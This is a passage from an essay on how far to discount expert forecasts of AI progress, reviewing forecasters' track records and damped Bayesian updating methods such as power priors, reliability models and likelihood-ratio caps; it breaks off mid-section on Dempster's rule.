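Experts can be wrong in different ways, which need different corrections. Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as always predicting costs that are too high. Noise is error that varies from one forecast to the next and averages out to zero. Overconfidence means giving probabilities that are too extreme or ranges that are too narrow.

Damping works well against overconfidence and noise. Suppose the correct contribution of an expert's statement to the log-odds of fast progress is either +0.7 or −0.7, and the forecaster sets λ at one half:

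| Error in the expert's statement | Correct contribution | Face value | After damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence: every contribution is doubled | +0.7 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| | −0.7 | −1.4 | −0.7 |
| Noise: 0.7 too high or too low at random | +0.7 | 0 or +1.4 | 0 or +0.7 |
| | −0.7 | −1.4 or 0 | −0.7 or 0 |
| Bias: always 0.7 too low | +0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| | −0.7 | −1.4 | −0.7 |

Damping removes the overconfidence and halves the average squared error from noise. With the biased expert, it happens to correct the pessimistic statement but leaves the optimistic one unchanged, so the contributions are still 0.35 too low on average. Adding 0.7 to each of this expert's statements would correct both. Damping can also make a biased statement worse. If the correct contribution were +1.4, the expert's statement would have a face value of +0.7, and halving it would give +0.35, which is further from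 the correct value.

The studies most strongly support correcting for overconfidence. Meng and colleagues found that actual costs often fell outside the experts' ranges, and that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models for 2030 as well. The 1967 list and Tetlock's study suggest the same problem in very different fields. The forecasts in Fye and colleagues' study often missed by years in both directions, which is evidence of noise too.

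The direction of experts' bias has varied between fields. Experts were too pessimistic about energy costs, while Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener were too optimistic about inventions in general. A forecaster therefore has no good reason to move all AI experts' forecasts earlier or later without evidence from AI itself.

Giving experts less weight also fails when the data are biased in the same direction. Suppose experts expect the cost of onshore wind to fall by 10%, the historical trend implies 12%, and the cost actually falls by 30%. Any weighted average of the two forecasts lies between 10% and 12%, so changing the weights hardly improves the forecast.

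## How accurate experts have been about AI

AI experts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Their record of predicting its effects on work, markets and politics is more mixed, and some prominent company leaders expected too much too soon. Nearly all the evidence comes from forecasts made five years ahead or less.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By September 2025, when the institute published a paper on the first results, 38 of the questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups had given these probabilities to what AI later achieved:

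| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, but the experts gave each of the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. They are not independent, since better language models could produce all four. As a rough correction, assuming a correlation of 0.8, the effective-number formula treats the four results as about 1.2 independent ones, which lowers the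 ratio to about 3.4 to 1. This still favours the experts, but it is weak evidence.

On the climate questions, by contrast, superforecasters were more accurate than domain experts. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields, experts expected more from the technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. This makes it harder to credit their better AI forecasts to knowledge of AI alone.

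Across all 38 questions, the experts forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as the superforecasters, and both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

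The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. A forecaster with a usable trend therefore has some reason to damp a single expert's forecast when it departs from that trend, and less reason to damp the median of a large group.

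The tournament also tested whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-range questions tended to hold particular views about long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero. Someone who predicted benchmark scores well deserves more weight on future benchmark scores, but these results are no reason to prefer that person's estimate of the risk of human extinction.

### Forecasts for one year ahead

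The best source for a closer look at benchmarks is the AI Digest survey, in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. They were not experts in the strictest sense. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less, so only about 15% of all respondents reported more than five years. They were also unusually bullish, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

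| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
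| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The no-change rule would have missed the Cybench result by 47 percentage points and the OSWorld result by 48, while the median forecasts missed by 20 and about 13. These forecasters did far better than the rule, whereas individuals in the tournament could not beat it, because benchmark scores change quickly and most of the tournament's quantities changed slowly.

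The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect because two errors partly cancelled out. While people were filling in the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it scored about 24%, up from the previous best of 2%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards. The Epoch AI author admits to a similar overestimate, having expected a score clearly above 50% after seeing o3. Part of the problem was that OpenAI had tested its own model. In Epoch AI's tests, o3 scored only 18.7%. The forecasters who overreacted were responding to a reported test result, so giving less weight to expert opinion would not have helped them.

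People underestimated progress on Cybench partly because many thought that labs would avoid reporting high scores, which might suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks. Others cited no trend and said only that the tasks were hard.

The intervals in the last column show how well forecasters judged their own uncertainty. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the 80% intervals contained the result, which is nearly perfect calibration. The experts in the energy studies, by contrast, gave ranges that were much too narrow. Five correlated benchmarks in one year are a small test, and only about two-fifths of respondents gave an interval, but the benchmark results give no reason to damp one-year benchmark forecasts for overconfidence.

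Revenue forecasts were overconfident. The survey's starting figure for OpenAI was several months old, which may explain part of the error. But even with an up-to-date baseline of $6.4 billion and threefold growth, the top of the range many respondents had in mind, the forecast would have been $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. The median forecast for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was only 30%, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give meaningful help to people with only basic training.

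People who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly more accurately than people who expected it by 2030, but the difference could easily be chance. Benchmark accuracy therefore gives a forecaster little help in deciding which group to believe about human-level AI.

### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. That summer the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked for the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median answer among 277 experts was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

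The first two figures are close to what the past alone would suggest. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. From September 2025 to the end of 2030 is about 5.3 years, and at a constant rate the chance of at least one solution in that time is

1 − e^(−0.04 × 5.3) ≈ 19%

The same calculation gives 9% by the end of 2027. Those are the chances of a solution by anyone, with or without AI. So the median expert's forecast was about what you would give if you expected AI to be involved in any solution but not to make one much more likely before 2030. The experts disagreed widely, though. A quarter gave at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

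#### The company statement that low forecasters dismissed

Experts with high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do it within a year or a year and a half. Experts with low forecasts mostly didn't mention this or dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

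Other forecasters who gave low estimates argued that the problems needed new concepts, and that AI could not produce these by recombining known techniques. One mathematician contrasted olympiad problems, which a gifted student can solve in an afternoon, with problems that can take up a whole career.

On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The question had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that solutions to the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time, or "blow up", as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts it. OpenAI also links to a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check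 each step.

Navier–Stokes was also the problem DeepMind had been working on. A competitor solved it about two months after the end of the period DeepMind's leader had named. The leader's statement was a much better forecast of the solution date than the experts' median.

Suppose a forecaster had put the chance that AI would solve a problem by 2030 at 20%, and had judged the DeepMind leader's statement three times as likely if that would happen as if it would not. Giving the statement full weight would have raised the forecast to 43%, using a λ of one half would have raised it to 30%, and dismissing the statement would have left the forecast unchanged. One success is not enough to choose among these policies, but it shows how dismissing a statement because of who made it can throw away inside information. Although the DeepMind leader had an interest in sounding optimistic, he also knew what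 his mathematicians were doing.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous of the remaining problems. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

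This surprised people who already knew about Navier–Stokes. According to Williams, superforecasters on the LEAP panel had given a 10% probability that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and prediction markets gave low odds for Riemann. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. After the tournament results and the 2025 survey, the superforecasters' figure looks like the same error again, although it could have been reasonable, since an event with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten.

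Some of the low forecasts in 2025 were partly about procedure. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many people who gave low forecasts thought this ruled out 2027 and perhaps 2030, whatever AI could do. If the question depended on an award, the 2026 proofs could not count before late 2028. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises that Alpöge's proof is formally verified, but it still wants rigorous human understanding and defends an unhurried evaluation. Because some forecasters were accounting for the award rules, the 20% was not purely an estimate of AI's ability.

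### How far experts changed their minds

In late 2025 the panel predicted how well AI would score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

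The result is imprecise because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, a score of 33% with a standard error of about 12 percentage points. According to a note beneath the institute's post, earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two. A score on a later set could also be lower. Even so, the experts' figure for 2030 looks much too low.

Surprises like this barely changed the panel's view of AI's long-run importance. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, panellists forecast AI's impact in 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the 264,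 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

This may be underreaction, but the averages can change little even when forecasts change a lot. If a panellist moves 10 percentage points of probability from level 8 to level 10, the forecast is very different, but the average rises by only 0.2. One point on this scale is the difference between electricity and agriculture, so a forecast can change substantially and still stay "within one point". An expert may also have expected quick benchmark progress all along while doubting that it would transform society by 2040.

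The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. In the tournament, experts had expected more from AI than superforecasters did, but by 2026 this pattern had reversed on some questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Their median dates for AGI were 2047 and 2050, respectively. A forecaster who amplified expert opinion because of the 2022 results would have been relying on a difference that no longer held for these questions.

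### When experts expected too much

Experts have also overestimated how much AI would help, as in METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools. METR had 16 experienced developers complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 39%, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

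The developers were also wrong about their own work. They expected AI to save 24% of their time, and still believed afterward it had saved 20%. This is a good reason to be cautious about any estimate of AI's usefulness based on asking its users, including the staff surveys behind the AI Futures Project's uplift figures.

METR's later findings point towards a speed-up. In a follow-up METR described in February 2026, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took about 4% less, with an interval that also included zero. METR regards these estimates as unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks they expected it to help with most. The experts were clearly wrong about early 2025, but it is less certain that they were wrong about the tools of a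 year later, since their forecast of 38% lies at the very edge of the first interval.

Company leaders have made some of the most visible mistakes. By September 2026, the misses recorded by AI Forecast Ledger included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code.

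Deadlines bias the site's results, as does its preference for loud predictions. Six of its eleven predictions were still open, including Yann LeCun's that human-level AI is a decade away and Demis Hassabis's that AGI will take five to ten years. A prediction that something dramatic will happen by 2025 can be judged wrong in 2025, while a more cautious one stays open for years. The early results of any such list will therefore overrepresent failures by people who expected fast progress, even if cautious forecasters later prove just as wrong.

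How a prediction is graded can affect an expert's record as much as the prediction itself. AI Forecast Ledger marks Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists as a miss because the number of radiologists in the US grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The growth refutes Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't measure whether AI reads scans better than people do. The site's only hit, an AI gold medal at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, is also hard to interpret because it comes from a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, which shows only that one of them thought the event more likely than the other did.

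Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was best to expect it in six to eighteen months.

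Todd's finding is a shift in dates rather than a damping factor, and it multiplies the leaders' waiting times by between one and three. The DeepMind statement fits, since it gave 12 to 18 months and the Navier–Stokes solution took about 20 from January 2025. Amodei's prediction about code may also fit, at least within AI companies, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported that AI writes most of their code. Musk's prediction does not fit yet. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so the finding suits his earlier position, although he counts himself among those who were too slow.

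### How wording moves the answer

Before calling an expert too slow or too fast, a forecaster needs to know exactly what the expert was forecasting. The largest known effect of wording comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report its survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023. The survey put the same kind of question in two ways:

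- When will unaided machines be able to accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers? The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047.
- When will it be possible to build machines that carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers? The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions ask about feasibility rather than adoption by employers. Taken literally, they should produce a date for occupations no later than the date for tasks, but the date for occupations is 69 years later. The researchers may picture clever software when they read about tasks, and surgeons or head teachers when they read about occupations. Pooling the two questions gives dates in between, which is probably why a later summary of these surveys could give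 a date as early as 2103 for an 80% chance of full automation.

Choosing between these dates affects a forecast more than any plausible λ would. If a forecaster's own median is 2040, moving halfway towards the experts gives about 2044 with the first wording and 2078 with the second.

The forecast date can also depend heavily on who is surveyed. The AI Digest survey used the same definition as the AI Impacts question about tasks, and half of its respondents expected such machines by 2030, 17 years before the AI researchers' date of 2047. AI progress may explain part of the difference, since the surveys were a little over a year apart, but AI Digest also recruited largely through its newsletter and social media.

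The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because it had presented the answers to one question as ordinary probabilities, when the question asked people to predict how the LEAP panel would answer later. The two can differ greatly. Someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will eventually describe AI progress as rapid should answer 30%, but if "rapid" requires a majority of the panel, that person's probability of rapid progress is close to zero.

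LEAP's AGI question also depends on the panel's judgement, since it asks when more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. A panellist who expects the technology in 2040, followed by a ten-year argument about whether it qualifies as AGI, should answer 2050. None of these differences is an error by the expert, so damping is the wrong remedy. Rewriting the scenario to match the question, or leaving the forecast out, is better.

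### Which kinds of forecast go wrong, and in which direction

The errors on AI differ by subject:

| Type of question | Usual direction of error | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores one year ahead | Small on average, more often too low than too high | AI Digest survey |
| Benchmark scores and contests several years ahead | Too slow | 2022 tournament, LiveCodeBench Pro |
| Solutions to famous mathematical problems | Too slow | Navier–Stokes, Riemann |
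| AI companies' revenue | Too low | AI Digest survey |
| Time that AI saves skilled workers | Too high | METR's first trial |
| Dramatic change by a date a company leader names | Too soon | AI Forecast Ledger, Todd |
| Public opinion and politics | Too much change | AI Digest survey, *What 2026 Looks Like* |

The last row is based partly on one forecaster's record. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, then AI agents, and roughly how much computation the largest training run of 2024 would use. But he also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, neither of which happened to the extent he expected. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027* are also roughly on track so far, but it wrongly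 predicted that China would centralise its AI companies by mid-2026.

Nardo's explanation is that forecasters could predict capabilities by extending steady trends, while nobody has such a trend for how voters will react to AI or whether the US and China will negotiate. This seems mostly right, but forecasters missed revenue by half even though it had a strong upward trend and a published baseline. People know about *What 2026 Looks Like* largely because so much of it came true, so it probably also makes that period's technical forecasts look more accurate than they were.

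The direction of these errors matters for damping because λ pulls a forecast back towards where it stood before the expert spoke. Forecasts of AI capabilities usually started out expecting progress to be too slow, so damping a sceptic's statement would have improved them, while damping an enthusiast's would have made them worse. On politics, people tended to expect too much change, so it was the enthusiast's statements that needed damping. A single λ for all expert commentary applies the same damping in each of these cases.

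## Computing a damped update

A damped update multiplies the contribution of expert commentary by λ and counts everything else in full:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + sum of data log-likelihood ratios + λ × sum of expert log-likelihood ratios

A log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The expert sum should cover only what remains after the forecaster has removed repeats and allowed for shared errors. Multiplying a logarithm by λ raises the original number to the power λ, so in ordinary odds the rule is

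posterior odds = prior odds × data ratios × (expert ratios)^λ

In the opening example, the prior is 30% and the benchmark jump has a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose the researcher's statement has a ratio of 4, even after allowing for the benchmark. With λ at one half:

- The prior and the benchmark together give log-odds of −0.154, or 46%.
- The statement's log-likelihood ratio is 1.386, so it adds half of that, 0.693.
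- The total is 0.539, a probability of 63%.

Other values of λ give these forecasts:

| λ | Statement's ratio after applying λ | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 46% |
| 0.25 | 1.41 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 63% |
| 1 | 4 | 77% |
| 1.5 | 8 | 87% |

At a weight of one half, two equally strong statements together count as much as one at full weight. The same rule applies to sceptics, so a statement with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 would count as 1/2 and take the forecast from 46% back to 30%.

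The order of the evidence makes no difference, because the rule only involves addition. Order does matter for some other ways of discounting an expert, such as moving halfway towards the researcher's own forecast of 80%. If the forecaster counts the benchmark first, the forecast moves to 46% and then 63%. If the forecaster counts the researcher's opinion first, it moves to 55% and then 71%.

### More than two scenarios

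With several scenarios, the forecaster multiplies each scenario's prior by the probability of the data in that scenario, and by the probability of the expert's statement raised to the power λ. Dividing each result by their total makes the probabilities sum to 100% again. Here the slower scenario from the opening example has two parts, steady progress and a plateau:

| | Fast | Steady | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
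| Prior | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of the benchmark jump | 60% | 36% | 15% |
| Chance of the researcher's statement | 80% | 22% | 8% |
| Forecast, λ = 0 | 46.2% | 46.2% | 7.7% |
| Forecast, λ = 0.5 | 63.4% | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Forecast, λ = 1 | 77.4% | 21.3% | 1.3% |

These numbers give the same overall likelihood ratios as before, 2 for the benchmark and 4 for the statement, so splitting the slower scenario does not change the probability of fast progress at full weight. With λ at one half, that probability is 63.4% instead of 63.2%, because the average of two square roots differs from the square root of an average.

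The difference can be larger. Suppose steady progress and a plateau were equally likely after the benchmark, and the researcher would make the statement 40% of the time under steady progress and never under a plateau. The overall ratio would still be 4, but treating them as separate scenarios would raise the damped forecast for fast progress to 71%. It's best to settle the list of scenarios before reading the experts, because the way they are divided can change the result.

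### Power priors and opinion pools

Statisticians use the same calculation to include data from old studies in the analysis of a new one. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, raise the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1 and count the current study in full. The old data have no effect at a power of 0 and get full weight at 1, as in ordinary Bayesian updating. Each old study can have its own power, just as a forecaster can use a different λ for each group of experts.

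Ibrahim and Chen use an earlier trial in 823 patients to help analyse a trial of the AIDS drug zidovudine in 183. When the earlier trial had an average power of 0.02, the 95% interval for the drug's effect ran from −0.82 to 0.57. Negative numbers mean less illness and death, but the interval includes zero, so the drug might have done nothing. When the average power was 0.53, the interval ran from −0.72 to −0.01, which just excludes zero. Because whether the drug seemed to work depended on the discount, they advise against relying on a single choice of weight. A forecaster could likewise publish the results for several values of λ, here 46%, 63% and 77%.

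The comparison is imperfect because an old trial's likelihood comes from recorded data, whereas the likelihood ratio for an expert's opinion is usually the forecaster's own guess. λ therefore also has to correct for errors in that guess.

There is a mathematical reason for using a power. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, cites a proof that the power prior is the best compromise between ignoring the old data and counting them in full, when the distance to each is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a forecast with two scenarios, the log-odds of the compromise lie a fraction λ of the way from the forecast that ignores the old data to the one that counts them in full. The 63% is halfway between 46% and 77% in log-odds.

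The damped forecast is therefore a logarithmic opinion pool of the two extremes, meaning a weighted average of their log-odds with weights that sum to one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, explain that such pools give the same answer whether people update on new information before or after pooling. For example, if another benchmark result arrives with a ratio of 2, applying it to the damped forecast of 63% gives 77%. Applying it to the two extremes, 46% and 77%, and then taking the halfway point in log-odds also gives 77%. An ordinary average of the two probabilities would give 76% if we averaged before updating and 75% if we updated first.

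Pooling the forecaster's probability with the expert's is a different calculation from a damped update. Suppose the researcher now gives fast progress a 50% chance, up from 20% before seeing some private evidence. The researcher's odds rose from 1/4 to 1, so the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. The damped rule moves a forecaster from 46% to 63%, while an equally weighted logarithmic pool of 46% and 50% gives only 48%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why the pool moves so little. In log-odds, an expert's probability is a prior plus the strength of the expert's evidence, so if everyone starts from the same prior, the pool averages their evidence instead of adding it.

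Averaging makes sense when people interpret the same information differently. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying instead when each person has private information, because the group then knows more than any member. If several climate experts start from a much lower prior and each reach 90% using separate evidence, the group's probability should be above 90%. The damped rule can represent cases in between by setting λ between 0, where the expert's evidence adds nothing new, and 1, where it counts in full.

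### An expert who may know nothing

The power rule weakens every statement by the same proportion in log-odds. But a forecaster may have a different worry, which is that the expert has no useful knowledge of the question at all. Suppose the expert is informative with probability r. An informative expert would make the statement with probability a in the fast scenario and b in the slower one. An uninformative expert would make it with probability n in either scenario, perhaps from habit. The likelihood ratio is then

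(r × a + (1 − r) × n) / (r × b + (1 − r) × n)

If r is 0, the ratio is 1 and the forecast doesn't change. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* uses a similar model, in which a typical source is more reliable than a randomizer but not perfectly reliable.

Let r and n both be 0.5. If an informative expert would make the statement 90% of the time in the fast scenario and 10% of the time in the slower one, the face-value ratio is 9. The reliability model, which allows for the expert's possible ignorance, reduces this to 0.70/0.30, or 2.3, while the power rule with λ = 0.5 reduces it to 3. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the face-value ratio is 99, and the reliability model gives 2.9 while the power rule gives 9.9.

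| Face-value ratio | Power rule, λ = 0.5 | Forecast from 46% | Reliability model, r = n = 0.5 | Forecast from 46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 55% | 1.4 | 55% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 63% | 1.9 | 61% |
| 9 | 3.0 | 72% | 2.3 | 67% |
| 99 | 9.9 | 90% | 2.9 | 71% |
| 999 | 31.6 | 96% | 3.0 | 72% |

For weak statements the two methods almost agree, and r does the same job as λ. They separate for extreme statements because someone who knows nothing can make an extreme claim as easily as a moderate one. In this example, there is always at least a 25% chance of hearing the claim in the slower scenario, however decisive it would be coming from an informed expert. The ratio can therefore never exceed 3. In general, the ceiling is

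1 + r / ((1 − r) × n)

Under the power rule, a sufficiently extreme claim can push the forecast arbitrarily close to certainty at any λ above zero, so a fixed λ gives extreme claims too much weight.

The gap matters most for claims that were already unlikely. Suppose the forecaster gives a scenario a 1% chance and the expert's statement has a face-value ratio of 99. The power rule raises the forecast to 9%, but the reliability model raises it only to 3%. An informative expert would have about a 2% chance of making such a claim, compared with 50% for an uninformative one. Hearing the claim therefore lowers the probability that the expert is informative from 50% to 4%. *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (2013) argues that people naturally reassess a source in this way after hearing what it says, which a fixed λ cannot represent.

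The probability n can also reflect an expert's habits. Suppose an enthusiast would predict fast progress 95% of the time and slower progress 5% of the time if uninformative, and would be right 90% of the time if informative. With r still at 0.5, this person's prediction of fast progress has a ratio of only 1.8 in favour of the fast scenario, while a prediction of slower progress has a ratio of 6.3 in favour of the slower one. A single λ would give both predictions the same strength.

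Statements from the same person must also be evaluated together. If one person makes two separate predictions, each with a face-value ratio of 9, the correct combined ratio is 4.1. Multiplying 2.3 by itself gives 5.4, which is too high because the person is either informative both times or uninformative both times. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) derives exact updates for a version of this problem in which the source's reliability can take any value from 0 to 1. There too, the effect of a new report depends on what the same source has already reported.

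The reliability model isn't always better than the power rule. It requires several guesses instead of one, and it assumes that an expert either has useful knowledge or has none, so it suits cases where the expert may be ignorant. If an expert knows the subject well but exaggerates, the power rule is the right correction even for extreme claims, and the reliability model would throw away real information.

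### Adding a cap

A forecaster can keep the power rule and add a cap. With a cap of 3, any damped ratio above 3 becomes 3, and any below 1/3 becomes 1/3. The statement with a face-value ratio of 99 then raises the 46% forecast to 72% instead of 90%, close to the 71% from the reliability model. The cap does not affect most ordinary statements.

The forecaster can use the formula to set the ceiling. With n at 0.5, the ceiling is 3 for an expert who is 50% likely to be informative, 9 for one who is 80% likely and 19 for one who is 90% likely. These ceilings are only as good as the estimate of r, but the forecaster can set them before hearing a dramatic claim.

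Capping a likelihood ratio is an old idea in statistics. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, studied how to choose between two hypotheses when the observations may not come exactly from either. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) explain in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* that the best protection against the worst case is to clip each observation's likelihood ratio at an upper and a lower threshold. The right thresholds depend on the two hypotheses and how much of the data might be contaminated.

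Underestimating the contamination is risky. Vallinayagam and colleagues construct cases where the true level is only slightly higher than the assumed one, but the clipped test is no better than guessing, even with unlimited data. If the contamination is overestimated, the test may need many more observations. Their results concern long series of independent observations, whereas a forecaster may have a dozen related statements. The results support having a cap, but a forecaster can't use them to decide whether it should be 3 or 10.

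According to Reznik, if old clinical data differ even slightly from current data, there is a similar ceiling on how much they can be worth, however many old patients there are. Suppose 50% of patients recovered in the old study and 57% recover now. Under his formula, the best power for 100 old patients is about 0.34, which makes them worth 34 current ones. For 1,000 old patients it is about 0.05, which makes them worth 48, and no number of old patients can be worth more than about 50. A forecaster who keeps λ fixed while collecting more commentary with the same flaw will eventually give it too much weight.

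The cap works best when applied once, to the total for each source. Suppose one person's statements have damped ratios of 6 and then 1/3, perhaps because they partly retracted a claim. The total is 2, which is below the cap. If the forecaster caps each running total instead, the first statement counts as 3 and the retraction brings the total down to 1. In the opposite order, the same statements would give a total of 2, so capping each running total makes the order matter again.

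A cap can also delay a justified change of mind. It would have limited the effect of Levent Alpöge's announcement of the Riemann proof in November 2026, but only until the next day, when independent mathematicians confirmed the proof by computer, because the cap doesn't affect hard data. A cap does more harm when nobody can check a claim for years.

In the experiments in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), people overreacted to signals that were right 50 to 60% of the time, but they overreacted less as signals became more accurate, and they tended to give strong signals too little weight. A forecaster who estimates likelihood ratios by intuition may therefore have already discounted the most informative statements, and a cap would discount them again. Writing down a and b separately should help, because it makes the face-value ratio explicit before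 any discount.

### Shafer's discounting

The statistician Glenn Shafer developed a third way to discount a source, which leaves some belief uncommitted. In *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions*, he gives the example of Betty, who says that a tree has fallen on his car. Witnesses like Betty have been reliable 90% of the time, so her statement justifies a 90% degree of belief that a tree fell. The other 10% stays uncommitted rather than counting as belief that no tree fell, because an unreliable witness may still happen to be right.

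*Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework* (Mercier, Quost and Denœux, 2006) sets out the general discounting rule. The user chooses a discount rate α, multiplies each of the source's beliefs by 1 − α and leaves the rest uncommitted. Suppose a researcher's new evidence, taken alone, gives 80% support to fast progress and 20% to slower progress. With α at 0.5, discounting leaves 40% on fast progress, 10% on slower progress and 50% uncommitted.

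Combining this with a 46% forecast uses Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster. The forecaster multiplies the probability of each scenario by all the belief that is compatible with it, then rescales:

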